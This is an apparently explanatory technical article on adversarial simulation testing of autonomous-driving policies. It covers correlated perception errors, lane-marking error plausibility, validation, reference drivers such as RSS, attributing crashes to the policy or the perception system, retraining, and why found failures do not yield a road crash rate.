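Heavy spray, for example, makes the front car harder to detect and may also make its driver brake suddenly. Suppose spray is present in 1% of the minutes that the ego vehicle spends behind another car. The front car brakes hard in 10% of those minutes, and the camera loses it in 20% of them. Each event occurs in 0.1% of all other minutes. For simplicity, we count any minute that contains both events, regardless of their exact timing.

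Over all minutes, the probability of hard braking is about 0.2% and that of a dropout is about 0.3%. Multiplying them gives 6 in a million, but spray alone produces both events in 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.20 of all minutes, or 200 in a million. The product is therefore too low by a factor of more than 30, and a tester who relied on it might discard a pattern that occurs about once every 5,000 minutes.

The correct calculation adds up the possible conditions c, such as spray and dry weather:

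P(q, e) = Σ P(c) × P(q | c) × P(e | q, c)

A tester can also directly estimate P(e | q), the probability of error pattern e given traffic q, by counting dropouts only in the minutes with hard braking. In this example the answer would be about 10%, and the tester wouldn't need to know that spray was responsible. But this takes a lot of recorded driving, because only 1 minute in 500 includes hard braking.

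The simple product can also be too high. If a camera misses 2% of cars overall but only 0.1% of those within 15 m, the overall rate overstates the probability of a dropout during a close cut-in by a factor of 20.

Fitted error models often leave out important conditions such as weather and lighting. Piazzoni and colleagues note that a model can reproduce the effects of rain, fog or darkness only if the recordings include them. Even then, a model that divides its data only by position and visibility will average over the weather. Separating wet from dry and day from night would turn the 480 combinations in the earlier example into 1,920, with much less data for each.

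A search with no weather variable could also combine braking that is possible only on dry tarmac with dropouts that happen only in spray. Choosing the weather first and using it to limit both the traffic and the errors would prevent this.

### Plausible errors in lane markings

For lane markings, a tester has to judge offsets, missing segments and ghost markings separately, because they have different causes and the published evidence for them differs.

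An offset often affects several markings at once. *HD Map Generation from Noisy Multi-Route Vehicle Fleet Data on Highways* (2023) divides the sideways error in its maps into a shared offset, caused by errors in the vehicles' estimated positions, and a remainder. With the shared offset removed, the average error was 0.27, presumably in metres. Because the maps combine many drives, this figure doesn't measure a single camera's error. A search could still use the same division, with one variable for the shared offset and smaller adjustments for individual markings.

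A camera turned 1° too far to one side would misplace both a lane marking and a car 50 m ahead by about 87 cm in the same direction, so the car would still appear to be in the correct lane. If a search moves the car's perceived position across the marking, the tester needs to explain why the error affects only one of them. For example, the car's position might come from radar and the marking's from a camera.

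The apparent width of the lane provides another check. If the errors on the left and right markings were independent, each with a standard deviation of 30 cm, the apparent width would have a standard deviation of 42 cm. A shared offset wouldn't change the width. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of lane-keeping systems in production cars, reports a nearly constant width in an example from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. That is some evidence against large independent errors. But a strict limit on width would also reject a plausible error at roadworks, where the system follows an old line on one side and a new line on the other.

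*OpenLKA* provides less evidence about shared offsets. It also checked that changes in the estimated lane position matched the car's measured sideways speed. An estimate that was always 50 cm too far left would pass both this check and the lane-width check, because its width and rate of change would be correct. The dataset includes recordings in heavy rain, with the status that the production system gave each line, such as solid or faded. These recordings could show when lines disappear, but a tester would need an independent reference to measure how far the remaining lines were from their true positions.

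*LSM* bases its tolerance for an offset on the widths of the lane and the vehicle. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 80 cm on each side, so a shared offset of 30 cm would leave it in its lane. This tolerance measures danger, which a tester should keep separate from plausibility, because a 1 m offset may be more dangerous than a 30 cm offset but also rarer.

The causes of missing segments are better documented. Over-exposure, traffic and sharp bends caused most of the misses in the KITTI test described earlier. *Real-time stereo vision-based lane detection system* (2018) reports a case where vehicles partly hid two markings and the software detected neither. Losing both markings of a lane at once is therefore a plausible error for a search to use when the car is behind a lorry, and multiplying two separate miss rates would understate the probability of that error.

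The same paper gives an example of a ghost marking, in which the software mistook another road marking that stood out more than the lane lines for a lane line. This suggests placing ghost markings where the road has arrows, old paint or other marks, since an invented line on clean tarmac is harder to justify. These examples come from one older algorithm, so they show that such errors happen but not how often they happen in current cars.

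Simulators can produce ghost lane markings that are unrelated to how real sensors behave. In *Advanced Lane Detection Model for the Virtual Development of Highly Automated Functions* (2021), a simulated lane sensor assigned lines to the wrong side because of how the digital road was drawn. It treated separate segments of a dashed line as complete lane boundaries. The result changed with a different model of the same road. A tester who finds a ghost marking in simulation should check the road model before attributing the error to the perception system.

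### Checking a criterion on held-out recordings

A tester can check a criterion on recordings that played no part in designing it. The check has to cover both kinds of mistake in the table:

1. Set aside whole drives, preferably from other places and weather. Neighbouring frames from one drive are too similar to provide an independent test.
2. Apply the criterion to the real error patterns in those drives. If the threshold is meant to reject the least likely 1%, it should reject about 1% of them.
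3. Create false patterns, for example by scattering the misses from a long gap across the drive, or by moving an error from a hidden car to a visible one. The criterion should reject many more of these.
4. Repeat the comparison separately for different distances, speeds and levels of visibility.

The scattering test would expose a weakness in the likelihood that Sadeghi and colleagues use. Their model calculates the probability of each detection separately, so if a car's distance and visibility stay about the same, ten misses in a row score the same as ten scattered ones.

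Their held-out data may also be too small for the percentiles they report. They tested the error model on the last 10% of the nuScenes validation recordings, about 15 recordings of 20 seconds each, or five minutes of driving in total. If they calculated the percentiles from one value for each of those recordings, there are too few values to distinguish the 95th percentile from the 99th.

Separate results for different conditions matter because an average can hide where a model fails. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) tests models that predict a position estimator's errors from the planned movement. One model reduced prediction loss by 2.33% overall, but the improvement was concentrated at high speeds and large offsets, where it reached 5.52%. The paper therefore claims validity only for the conditions and prediction times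 it tested. A PEM for driving needs the same restriction, especially because a search may move the traffic into conditions that were rare in the recordings.

Piazzoni and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a perception error model is valid only if the vehicle behaves much as it would with the real perception system. For a model fitted to real recordings, checking this requires physical tests, which also check the simulator's model of the vehicle. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier, but they call it arguably less effective. A difference that looks small in the error statistics might occur just when the policy has to brake.

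Even matching outputs on real and synthetic images may not be enough to show that an error pattern is plausible. *C-DFF* (2026) compares how perception networks respond to real driving images and synthetic copies of them. It checks whether the parts of the image that determine the output belong to the same kinds of object in both versions, and it found differences between the networks it tested. If a detector finds a car from its outline in the real image and from its shadow in the synthetic one, the outputs agree, but they may stop agreeing when a search moves the car out of the sunlight.

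### Rare errors and weak regions of the model

The errors that matter most to a search are often the ones with the least data. The nuScenes dataset covers about 5.6 hours of driving, so an error that happens once every 100 hours has only about a 5% chance of appearing in it. Only two frames a second are labelled, so the dataset is also little use for measuring the length of detection gaps shorter than half a second.

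Errors in the reference data add to the problem. If human labels are wrong in 1 of 1,000 cases and the detector is wrong in 1 of 10,000, about ten out of eleven disagreements will be labelling errors. A tester can check a few important disagreements by hand, but a model fitted automatically will also learn the labelling errors.

Two models can match on everything that is easy to measure and still differ in how often they produce rare errors. Suppose every miss has an 80% chance of continuing into the next report. Gaps then last five reports on average, and about 1 in 650 lasts at least 30 reports, or three seconds. Suppose instead that 80% of gaps are brief flickers averaging two reports, and the other 20% come from blocked views and average 17 reports. The average is still five, and the overall miss rate can be the same, but about 1 gap in 29 lasts three seconds or more. To distinguish the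 models, a tester has to compare how many gaps reach each length, and a short recording may contain hardly any long ones.

A search makes such mistakes more harmful because it looks for crash-causing patterns that the model rates as likely. Suppose 1,000 harmful patterns are equally improbable, and the model's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the pattern the model rates most likely will appear about 1,700 times as likely as it is. The model might be accurate enough for random sampling, but a search picks out its worst overestimates.

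This could easily happen in the model of Piazzoni and colleagues, which fills zones that have no data with values from neighbouring zones. A search could move a car into such a zone and choose an error that the neighbouring data make plausible, even if a gap between two sensors' fields of view makes real errors there completely different. The search could then raise a false alarm, or miss a real danger because the borrowed values understate the errors.

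Average results can hide such weaknesses. Without the safeguard described earlier against overly wide latent distributions, EMPERROR imitated DETR3D only slightly less well, with an error area of 0.044 instead of 0.038 for precision and 0.061 instead of 0.053 for position. The published comparisons also don't separately test the rarest outputs of the final version.

One safeguard is to fit a second PEM to different recordings and use it to score the patterns the search finds. The search exploits only the first model's mistakes, so a pattern that depends on one of them will probably score badly on the second model. This doesn't help if both models make the same mistake, for example because neither set of recordings includes snow.

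The tester can also use the error patterns found to decide what to record next. If a crash depends on losing a half-hidden car at 20 m, an hour of repeated runs past a parked car on a test track would provide far more relevant data than an hour of ordinary driving. If 300 independent runs produce no such dropout, the probability of one per run under those conditions is probably below 1%. The tester can compare this limit with the probability that the PEM assigned.

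## Deciding what a found failure shows about the policy

A crash under adversarial traffic and perception errors doesn't always mean that the policy made a wrong decision. It can happen in three ways:

- The decision was wrong even given the perceived state. For example, the list showed the front car braking and the policy accelerated.
- The decision was reasonable given the perceived state but wrong on the road. For example, the policy kept its speed because the lane looked empty, but there was a car in it.
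- No policy could have avoided the crash. For example, a pedestrian stepped out 10 m in front of a car travelling at 25 m/s, with no room to steer.

Whether a crash was avoidable depends partly on how early in the drive the analysis starts. A policy that hit a pedestrian might have avoided the crash if it had slowed down earlier, beside a row of parked cars. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions by examining how a drive could have ended differently, so that developers can concentrate on defects in the planner.

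### A car that never appears on the list

Suppose a broken-down car is in the ego vehicle's lane and the perception system never detects it. The policy's input shows an empty lane at every update, so the vehicle keeps its speed and hits the car. A policy that braked for this input would also brake on empty roads. The crash therefore seems to reveal a fault in the perception system and nothing about the policy.

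One reply is that good drivers allow for what they can't see. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, make this duty a formal rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving that they developed at the company Mobileye. Wherever something blocks the view, the vehicle must assume that another road user may be there, moving at any reasonable speed. A car leaving a side road next to a building must approach slowly, but it may assume that nobody on the main road is driving faster than a set limit.

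This rule applies to places the vehicle has identified as hidden from its sensors, so it doesn't cover the broken-down car, which was in plain view. A policy that treated every apparently empty place as possibly occupied could hardly move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a much milder precaution for a similar reason. If drivers at 30 m/s always had to allow for a stationary car hidden in front of the car ahead, they would have to stay about 45 m back, even with braking at 10 m/s². People often drive closer than that on motorways.

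The reply is stronger when the input gives some reason for doubt. If fog limits reliable detection to 40 m, a policy that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.2 s delay can slow to 20 m/s, at which speed it needs about 37 m to stop. If other cars keep swerving around an apparently empty spot, the policy can slow down there. However, the policy can allow for fog only if its input includes the detection range. If the input list doesn't distinguish "empty" from "not visible", the developer has to change the input before retraining can help.

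### Replaying the crash four ways

To diagnose a crash, a tester can first replay the scenario in simulation with both the adversarial traffic and the perception errors, with each alone, and with neither. The tester uses the replay with both to check whether the crash is repeatable. The table shows what the other three replays imply.

| Other replays that crash | Policy | Perception system | Test |
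| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | can't cope with this combination, though it may have reacted reasonably to its input | contributed to the crash | found a combined failure |
| Traffic alone | fails with correct perception, unless the crash was unavoidable | wasn't needed for the crash | should repeat the search with milder traffic |
| Perception errors alone | fails in ordinary traffic when this error occurs | makes an error that is dangerous without unusual traffic | could have found this with fixed traffic |
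| Neither disturbance | may fail in ordinary driving | wasn't needed for the crash | may have a faulty starting position or simulator, which the tester should check first |

The braking example belongs in the top row, because neither the hard braking nor the dropout causes a crash by itself. If the policy crashes with the traffic alone and also with the errors alone, the search has probably found two failures that need separate fixes. The tester should also check what the ego vehicle hits, because with correct perception the policy might swerve the other way and hit a different car.

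Before the replays, the tester has to define ordinary traffic, for example by having the adversarial agent keep a constant speed. The program should store each position error relative to the agent's true position, so that the error stays the same when the agent returns to its ordinary path. If the policy's outputs are random, one replay isn't enough. A policy that crashes in 30% of runs with the adversarial traffic alone has a 70% chance of passing a single replay, but only about a 3% chance of passing all ten if the tester runs ten.

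*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) proposes a similar test, which replaces every component except the planner with an idealised version. If the vehicle still breaks the rule, the planner is the root cause. If it doesn't, the method rules out the planner and examines the other components. The test is too lenient for combined failures, because it would rule out a policy that swerves violently away from every ghost car but drives well with perfect perception.

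Many end-to-end policies have no input for the true state, so the tester has to compare scenes instead of supplying it. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) pairs each scene with an edited copy that contains a hazard. Some of the policies it tested hardly changed course and drove into the danger area. Others reacted in the wrong direction or too weakly, so a change of course doesn't show that a policy handled the hazard. *CorrectAD* (2025) prompts an AI model to attribute the collision in a video to the foreground, the background or the weather. Neither method separates a missed detection from a bad decision.

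### Running a reference driver

The replays show which disturbances were necessary for the crash, but not whether the policy should have handled them. To judge that, the tester lets a reference driver, a simple model of acceptable driving, control the ego vehicle in the same scenario.

If the policy crashed with adversarial traffic but no perception errors, the reference driver should receive the true state. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the policy probably made a bad decision. If it also crashes, the crash may have been unavoidable.

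If the crash needed both the adversarial traffic and the perception errors, the policy's safe drive through that traffic with correct perception shows that the crash was avoidable. The reference driver should then be tested with the same perception errors. If it avoids the crash, the tested policy probably should have avoided it too. If it crashes, the tested policy's decision may have been reasonable given the perceived state.

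RSS can serve as a reference driver. For a car following another in the same lane, it sets a minimum gap:

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during this time and must then brake at b_r or harder. The parameter b_f is the hardest braking to expect from the front car. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the distance the rear car covers before it stops.

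When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one ahead, as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_f and doesn't reverse.

The table applies the formula to the braking example, with both cars at 25 m/s, a = 2 m/s² and b_r = 6 m/s².

| Response time ρ | Front car's hardest braking b_f | Minimum gap |
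| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 s | 6 m/s² | 6.7 m |
| 0.7 s | 6 m/s² | 24.0 m |
| 0.2 s | 8 m/s² | 19.7 m |

With the values in the first row, the policy's 15 m gap is safe, so the policy followed the rule and still crashed when the front car disappeared from its perception. If ρ also has to cover a half-second dropout, the policy was driving too close. It was also too close, even with perfect perception, if it had to expect the front car to brake at 8 m/s².

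The verdict therefore depends on the parameters, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set. More cautious values require a longer following distance. With no upper limit on the front car's braking, the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and stay 59 m back in this example. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) also notes that the responses RSS requires can be harsh, reducing comfort and fuel efficiency.

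The moment when the reference driver takes over also matters. Suppose it has a reaction time of 0.75 s and takes over just as the front car starts to brake. If both cars brake equally hard, it would need a gap of 18.75 m, so even with correct perception it would crash where the tested policy stopped safely. If it had driven from the start, it could have kept a longer gap. Starting it early is fairer unless another car created the short gap by cutting in. In that case, under RSS, the other driver is responsible for a reckless cut-in, but the ego vehicle must still avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another.

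### Attributing generated crashes to the policy

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies a reference driver to large numbers of generated crashes. Its generator, CARS, scores the threat from each surrounding vehicle at every step, using measurements such as distance and closing speed. The highest-scoring vehicle becomes the adversary, and CARS switches to a different one only if that vehicle has the highest score for five steps in a row. A diffusion model trained on traffic data produces the adversary's movements, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that the adversary approaches and hits the ego vehicle.

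After a crash, the program repeats the adversary's path exactly but lets a reference driver control the ego vehicle's speed. If the reference driver avoids the collision, CARS attributes the crash to the tested policy. The researchers use three reference drivers:

- the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), part of a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which reacts after 0.75 s and brakes at up to 6 m/s²
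- a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver
- a driver based on RSS

Xiao and colleagues tested CARS and three other generators against a learned planner in nuScenes scenes, without adding perception errors. The table gives the share of crashes attributed to the policy, and the share of time steps in which the adversary exceeded limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes).

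| Generator | FSM | Japanese model | RSS | Steps over the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

CARS produced 408 crashes. In 73.8% of them, all three reference drivers avoided the crash, and in 2.2%, none did. SafeSim's figures are based on only about 29 crashes, so the true share that all three drivers avoid could be from about 28% to 62%, but even the upper end is well below the 73.8% for CARS. Bezier-CAT is a rule-based generator inspired by CAT, so its results are weak evidence about CAT itself.

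With two other planners, FSM attributed 88% and 86% of the crashes to the policy. The share fell to 76% on Chinese motorways and 58% at German roundabouts. The reference drivers can brake but not steer, and Xiao and colleagues give this as a reason for the lower share at roundabouts.

The paper describes CARS as optimising for crashes attributable to the policy, but the printed reward doesn't include a reference driver. It rewards the adversary for approaching and hitting the ego vehicle and penalises it for taking too long. The high share of attributable crashes may instead come from the adversary's gentler movements, which leave more time to react. The adversary's peak acceleration averaged 2.3 m/s² with CARS and 6.1 m/s² with STRIVE.

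The replay formula may also make the reference drivers look too capable, because it subtracts the effect of their braking from the ego vehicle's speed in the original drive. If the policy was already braking at 4 m/s² and FSM adds 6 m/s², the car slows at 10 m/s², well beyond FSM's own limit. The paper calls 88.7% a lower bound on the share of avoidable crashes, but the proof assumes that the replayed braking is physically admissible. Another condition, as printed, has the opposite effect, because FSM brakes only if the adversary is moving sideways towards the ego vehicle and so would ignore a car that brakes straight ahead.

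"Attributable" also has a narrow meaning here. If the adversary steers into the ego vehicle and a careful driver could have braked in time, CARS attributes the crash to the policy, although most people would blame the other driver. Under RSS, both drivers can be responsible if neither responded properly.

### Shrinking the error until the crash disappears

When a crash occurs only with a perception error, the tester can next find the smallest error that still causes it, with a search like the one Sadeghi and colleagues use. In the braking example, a dropout that begins when the braking does must last more than 0.4 s to cause the crash, because the policy's usual delay takes 0.2 s of the 0.6 s available.

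Engineers can compare this threshold with the gaps recorded in the perception system's logs. If a single missed report causes the crash, the policy is fragile, because every detector occasionally misses one. If the crash needs a three-second gap in plain view, the perception system is the more obvious thing to fix. For cases in between, the developer can set in advance the longest gap the policy has to cope with, and require the perception system to keep longer gaps below an agreed rate. With a limit of 0.3 s, the crash in the braking example would count against the perception system, while with a limit of 0.5 s it would count against the policy.

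A smaller perception error can be more dangerous than a larger one. A car that appears 3.5 m too far left may seem to be driving normally in the next lane, while one that appears 1.5 m too far left may seem to be drifting across the line and make the policy swerve. The tester should therefore try several sizes of error rather than assume that any error smaller than the first safe one is also safe.

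### Standards for traffic and perception

A reference driver needs limits on what other road users might do. The engineering association IEEE's standard 2846-2022 sets out a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) explains how to choose and check values for these assumptions in a given situation. For example, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the method to driving data and expressed the assumptions as limits on vehicles' movements.

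If an adversarial agent stays within the standard's limits, the policy has to allow for its behaviour. If the agent brakes much harder than the limit, the crash is weaker evidence against the policy. But the standard concerns the behaviour of other road users, so it doesn't specify which perception errors a policy must tolerate. IEEE's working group warns that following the recommended practice doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

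ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 distinguishes a performance insufficiency, a technical limitation such as a camera's limited range, from an insufficiency of specification, such as an incomplete rule for following distance. A triggering condition is the circumstance that makes either one lead to dangerous behaviour.

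In the braking example, glare might be the triggering condition that makes the camera stop detecting the front car. The camera has a performance insufficiency, and the policy has an insufficiency of specification if nobody specified a following distance that allows for dropouts. ISO calls these multiple-point functional insufficiencies because neither causes the crash without the other, so a tester can report both instead of choosing one. In the example of the undetected broken-down car, the insufficiency would be single-point if the missed detection led directly to the crash.

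ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so it doesn't cover someone deliberately blinding a sensor. Its definition of unreasonable risk refers to society's moral standards and doesn't set a maximum crash rate. ISO lists the standard as due for revision.

### Repair and retraining

Some failures have a simple fix, such as enforcing a minimum following distance outside the neural network. *ROCAS* (2024) traces accidents to individual software settings where it can, such as the planner's yield distance in one accident involving Apollo. A learned policy has few settings of this kind, so its developers often have to retrain it.

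The experiments described earlier suggest that retraining helps, at least with dangerous traffic. P3 improved on AdvSim scenes after retraining on them, but some of the gain could come from learning patterns specific to the generator. The ADV-0 result is more convincing because the ADV-0 policies also did better in recorded dangerous scenes. For perception errors, Turlej's policies benefited from training with lasting errors, but he drew those errors at random. None of these experiments retrained a policy on crashes that happen only when adversarial traffic and a perception error occur together.

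Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers can overfit a system to its test scenarios. Suppose a developer retrains a policy on a few hundred crashes in which the front car disappeared just before it braked. The policy could learn to brake hard whenever a car disappears. Turlej's sensor model produces one such dropout every 100 seconds, so the policy would brake hard 36 times an hour while following a car, nearly always for no reason. The training data should therefore include many harmless dropouts. The final test should use ordinary traffic as well as failures from a different generator.

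Retraining can't teach a policy to react to something absent from its input. If the policy receives only the current list of detected objects, a lane with a deleted car looks the same as an empty lane. The policy can learn to keep a longer gap before the car disappears, but it needs some memory of earlier lists to respond during the dropout. Unavoidable crashes are also poor training examples, because no action would have prevented them and training on them may make the policy too cautious.

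Saved failures can also serve as regression tests, which developers repeat after every software change. A new policy might pass one only because it reaches the scene half a second later and the adversarial agent misses it. A short search around each saved scenario guards against this. It also helps to record the smallest harmful error, because if that grows from 0.4 s to 0.8 s, the policy has improved even if it still crashes in the original test.

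Retraining also produces a new policy, and the simulator may be less accurate for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a new policy that occasionally does something strange and confuses human drivers. A simulator that accurately predicted the old policy's crash rate might not model how those drivers react.

### Why found failures don't give a crash rate

Because the search is designed to find crashes, the fraction of its runs that end in a crash is a poor estimate of how often the policy would crash on the road. To estimate the road crash rate, the tester has to correct for how the search chose its scenarios, for example with importance sampling, and needs realistic probabilities for both the traffic and the perception errors.

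Ordinary test driving avoids this correction but takes a very long time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. A policy with that risk would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident.

Counting failures before and after a repair doesn't measure how much safer the policy has become. Suppose a search finds ten ways to crash. Nine would each happen once in 10 million hours of driving, and the tenth once in 1,000 hours. Fixing the nine rare ones cuts the number of known failures by 90% but lowers the combined crash rate of all ten by less than 0.1%.
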